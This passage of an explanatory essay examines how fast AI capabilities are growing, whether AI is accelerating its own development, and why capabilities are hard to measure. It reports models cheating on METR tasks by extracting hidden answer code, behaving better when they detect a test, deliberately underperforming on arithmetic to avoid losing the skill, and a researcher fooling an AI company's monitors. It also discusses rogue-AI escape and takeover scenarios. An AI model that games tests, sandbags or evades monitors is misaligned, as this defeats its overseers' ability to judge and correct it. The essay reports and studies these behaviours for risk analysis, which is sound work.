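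Slow adoption limits the power of AI systems, much as restricting their access does, but it helps less against an agent that breaks in. A hospital that delays using AI may also delay using it to defend its computers, while attackers can adopt a new model the day it is released. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reply to worries about a gradual transfer of decisions to AI than to worries about a sudden attack.

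### Is AI speeding up its own development?

So far the doubling time has been a fixed number, but it could shrink if AI did more of the work of building AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", and put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry.

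The best outside evidence is a METR report from 5 November 2026, based on access to Anthropic's internal data between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the pace doubled, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and growth over two years would rise from 64-fold to about 4,000-fold.

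Anthropic's own published estimates were lower and had not reached a doubling. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) that the models' documentation gave a speed-up of 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5 and at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is well within METR's margin of error, and the two sets of estimates may describe the same acceleration a few weeks apart.

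Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but this evidence is weaker still, and METR gave it very little weight. In May METR had already criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about risk from a staff survey. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

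The acceleration has other possible explanations. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. These explanations cast more doubt on METR's 80 per cent than on its conclusion that progress has sped up.

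Even a real speed-up might not sustain itself. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this cycle would keep accelerating AI progress even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They estimate that every 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index. The cycle therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

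They then estimate the actual figure from the experience of engineers at Anthropic, who said that Claude made them about four times as productive after models had improved by 16 points. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each one raised productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly four. That is well below 15 per cent, and the engineers probably overestimated the gain. But 9 per cent is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill wrote for METR in July that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

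A METR experiment that month found only modest gains from AI working alone. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1 per cent improvement. This suggests that returns diminish quickly on a well-studied problem. But researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant, and it may be more useful in that role.

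The time each cycle takes also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can run away towards infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If companies needed three months to build and test each new model, they could complete only eight cycles in two years, although each could bring a large improvement. But slower acceleration would still be enough to disrupt a two-year response.

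We also can't wait for visible acceleration to settle the matter. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can begin to amplify themselves before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without any such amplification. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation, so its evidence does not support that much confidence.

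### When to act and when to watch

The formula can also be used to work out when to start. If a threat will grow 64-fold during the response, people have to start by the time it has 1/64 of the strength they fear. With the firm that doubles every three years, they can wait until it has about 63 per cent of that strength. It can therefore make sense to start work on a fast-growing threat while it is still so much weaker than a corporation that the work seems far too early.

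But the rule works only if the thing that is growing causes the harm, which is roughly true of hacking. AISI's tasks are simplified, but an AI that can complete longer attacks is more dangerous to badly defended computers. Replacing old systems in hospitals and factories takes years. Better security also protects against human criminals, so little of the money spent on it would be wasted if AI progress slowed. AI's growing hacking skill is a good reason to start improving security now, even though no rogue AI has the power of a large company.

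The same trend is a much weaker reason to prepare for an AI that takes over a country. A takeover would require money, hardware and human allies, and no measured trend shows a rogue AI acquiring any of these at a steady rate. Expensive or restrictive measures against it need evidence beyond a rising test score. It makes sense to watch for warning signs, such as agents that pay for their own computers, survive attempts to remove them or recruit people who know what they are helping with. If a defence would take two years to build and such a sign might appear only six months before the danger, work on the slowest parts of the defence has to begin before the sign appears.

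## Can anyone tell how capable an AI system has become?

People who plan to act when AI reaches a dangerous level need some way to tell when it has. Outsiders judge the capability of companies and armed groups mostly by their resources. A listed company publishes audited accounts, and its payroll shows how many people it employs. Intelligence agencies estimate how much money a terrorist group has, how many members it has and whether it can obtain dangerous materials. These measures are indirect but a fair guide to what an organisation can do, because organisations usually need more people and money to do more, and they seldom acquire either quickly.

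Estimates of capability can be badly wrong. American intelligence agencies overlooked Aum Shinrikyo before the subway attack, although it had thousands of followers and had built a chemical plant, mainly because they were not looking. But AI developers have misjudged what a system could do even when they could examine it as closely as they liked.

### Why developers have to test

AI developers have to run tests to find out what a model has learned, because its abilities come from training rather than design. They can't calculate those abilities the way an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry before anyone builds it.

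OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that doesn't depend on particular tasks. It shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before it learns to reason and follow instructions in later stages. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 could do far more, mostly because of the later stages of training. Figures from different companies are also hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. Regulators might get an early sign of a much stronger model from its perplexity, but they couldn't use it to learn what the model could do.

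Developers therefore still need tests, but tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have needed clearer instructions, better tools or more time. A capable model looks weak when testers are poor at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and effort to draw out the most a model can do.

### One model, two scores

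ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize, shows how much elicitation can matter. The games come without instructions or a stated objective, so the player has to work out the rules and how to win (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

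The two scores came from different harnesses, a harness being the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other used features that OpenAI had designed for its models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort:

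| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

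OpenAI had come across the problem two months earlier, when the low scores of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled its staff. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves, so the model had to work out each game again and again. Changing two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Although OpenAI had trained the model and sold it to customers, it did not know at first how well the model could play.

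The standard harness is fairer for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

The higher score is the better guide to danger, because a rogue AI would have no reason to limit itself. It might also build its own tools. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. But the games have fixed rules and definite solutions, so a near-perfect score on them is weak evidence that a system could outwit a government. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

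### Eleven hours or 270?

METR's time horizon has a different problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of its 50 per cent time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

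| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of roughly four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

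None of the three methods measures quite what someone worried about rogue AI wants to know. Treating cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether a model can do honest work. But a rogue AI would cheat if it could, and finding a weakness in a test takes some of the same skill as finding one in a company's network. Still, a model that steals the answer to a 200-hour task has not shown that it can do 200 hours of work.

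Still, other test results and the long-term trend led METR to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. People can have a reasonable idea of a model's limits without a reliable measurement of its capabilities.

Measuring long tasks is difficult even when models don't cheat. METR's warning about results above 16 hours reflects a shortage of suitable tasks. In January, METR (2026) announced a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Horizons differ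 even more between fields, and a January note by METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. One task was to design a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgements like these cover important work that a computer can't mark, but they are slow and leave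 more room for disagreement.

### Better at tests than at work

Tidy test tasks can make models look stronger than they are, just as poor elicitation makes them look weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Even METR's most cautious scoring had put GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success at 50 per cent on tasks that would take a person 11 hours. The success of OpenAI's agents also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

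Naam uses data of this kind to argue that tests exaggerate what AI can do, and he is probably right about ordinary research. For a rogue AI, the gap between test results and practical ability matters less in break-ins, where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, than in a long secret campaign, which is closer to messy office work. METR found that early-2026 agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions. A single capability score doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to the dispute over whether a weak actor can be dangerous.

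### Models that notice the test

A model may also realise it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But it also made the model more likely to reason that it was being tested, and in further experiments models behaved better when they believed this. An unknown part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

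Models can hide ability as well as bad behaviour. In an earlier Apollo experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 per cent of a set of multiplication problems right when it had a reason to do well, but only 34 per cent after reading a document indicating that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. A low score therefore isn't always a sign of low ability. The researchers set up the situation to tempt the model, so the result doesn't show that models commonly do this.

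Companies have cheated tests in much the same way. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Unlike those cars, a language model can recognise that a task looks artificial without being programmed to do so. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions in ordinary driving, and AI developers can likewise check how their models behave in real work.

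Good behaviour is harder to interpret. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If both good and bad behaviour are grounds for worry, behaviour in tests can't reassure anyone by itself. METR says outsiders also need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether a model has really improved.

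### Experts have been surprised

Past forecasts are another check on how well people understand AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, when AI would reach certain milestones. The experts on average gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

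People who work on measuring AI have made similar mistakes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she expected the longest 50 per cent time horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had put one model at roughly 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. She didn't take the exact figure literally, but decided her forecast had been much too cautious. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people to solve an unfamiliar game. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect to find that AI development at Anthropic had accelerated substantially.

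But these errors mostly concern test scores and the pace of development. Forecasts of AI's performance on real work have sometimes been too high. Naam estimates that the AI 2027 scenario overstated the length of research tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. This record gives forecasters good reason to raise their predictions of test results, less reason to raise their predictions of what AI will do outside tests, and almost none to conclude that AI will be hostile.

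### Powerful black boxes

AI Impacts sets out an argument that the lack of understanding is itself dangerous. This "powerful black boxes" argument has four steps:

1. People have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works.
2. Developers create modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a random system towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms it ends up using.
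3. Systems that people don't understand are more likely to have unwanted effects.
4. If such systems are powerful, the unwanted effects may be catastrophic.

The first step is doubtful. People baked with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers explained how it relieves pain. AI Impacts makes a similar point about biological products in general. However, aspirin stays the same, so doctors could learn its effects from long experience. AI companies replace their models every few months, and some of what people learned about the old model may not apply to the new one.

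AI Impacts also objects that even if opacity makes AI more dangerous, the harm may not be large enough to threaten humanity. This seems right. The fourth step applies only to powerful systems, so the argument can't show that a weak system deserves concern. Opacity makes it harder to rule out a bad outcome, but how bad that outcome could be depends on what the system can do and access.

### What developers can see

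In some ways, AI is much easier to study than a company or a terrorist group. A developer can copy a model, put it in the same situation thousands of times and record everything it does, whereas police can't replay a terrorist's decision. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3 per cent (three divided by the number of runs, at 95 per cent confidence). But the rate can be much higher under other conditions. Mythos 5 behaved well almost everywhere but usually attacked GitHub from one particular starting point.

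Developers can also read much of a model's reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models of early 2026 needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, playing an AI trying to get past the company's monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But if the monitors had had access to the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

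Researchers can also partly examine a model's inner workings, an approach called interpretability. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Finding an aim that researchers planted is probably easier than finding one that nobody intended, but investigators of a human conspiracy have no comparable way to examine its members.

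Much of this would help even after an AI escaped. The developer would normally still have the original model and could test copies of it to predict what the escaped one might do. The predictions would get worse as the escaped system gathered new tools and notes, but police hunting a human fugitive have no copy of the person to test.

However, the company decides who can examine its systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that bank examiners work under much stricter standards of independence than METR. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their November report, which the company then heavily redacted. METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. Outsiders also need a company's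 permission to test its unreleased models, which may be its strongest. METR was able to test such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

### What the uncertainty justifies

Poor measurement is a good reason to leave a wider margin for error. Suppose a company wants safeguards in place before a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours. METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol an estimate of 11.3 hours, with 40 hours at the top of the confidence interval. The company would need the safeguards by the time the model's estimate reached about 11 hours. Better tests would narrow the interval and let the company wait longer.

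Uncertainty about an AI's capability can also raise the expected harm. In the earlier table of invented odds, a rogue AI that made an attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Suppose testers can't tell whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and consider all three equally likely. The average is 3.7 in 1,000, nearly four times the middle figure, because the 1 in 100 possibility contributes most of the total.

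This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse. Adding 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 to the list, again with equal weight, would raise the average to about 22 in 1,000, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. People who include the higher figure need evidence that it is realistic. Uncertainty about what a system can do, however great, is also not evidence that it would attempt a catastrophe.

Testers can look for evidence of dangerous capabilities by giving models the best available tools, plenty of time, and tasks that require stealth and long-term planning. If strong models keep failing under those conditions, and outside investigators with full access find no sign that they are deliberately underperforming, developers can reasonably reduce the safety margin they leave for undetected capabilities. If the models start to succeed, companies and governments will have evidence for concern,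 not just uncertainty about what the models can do.
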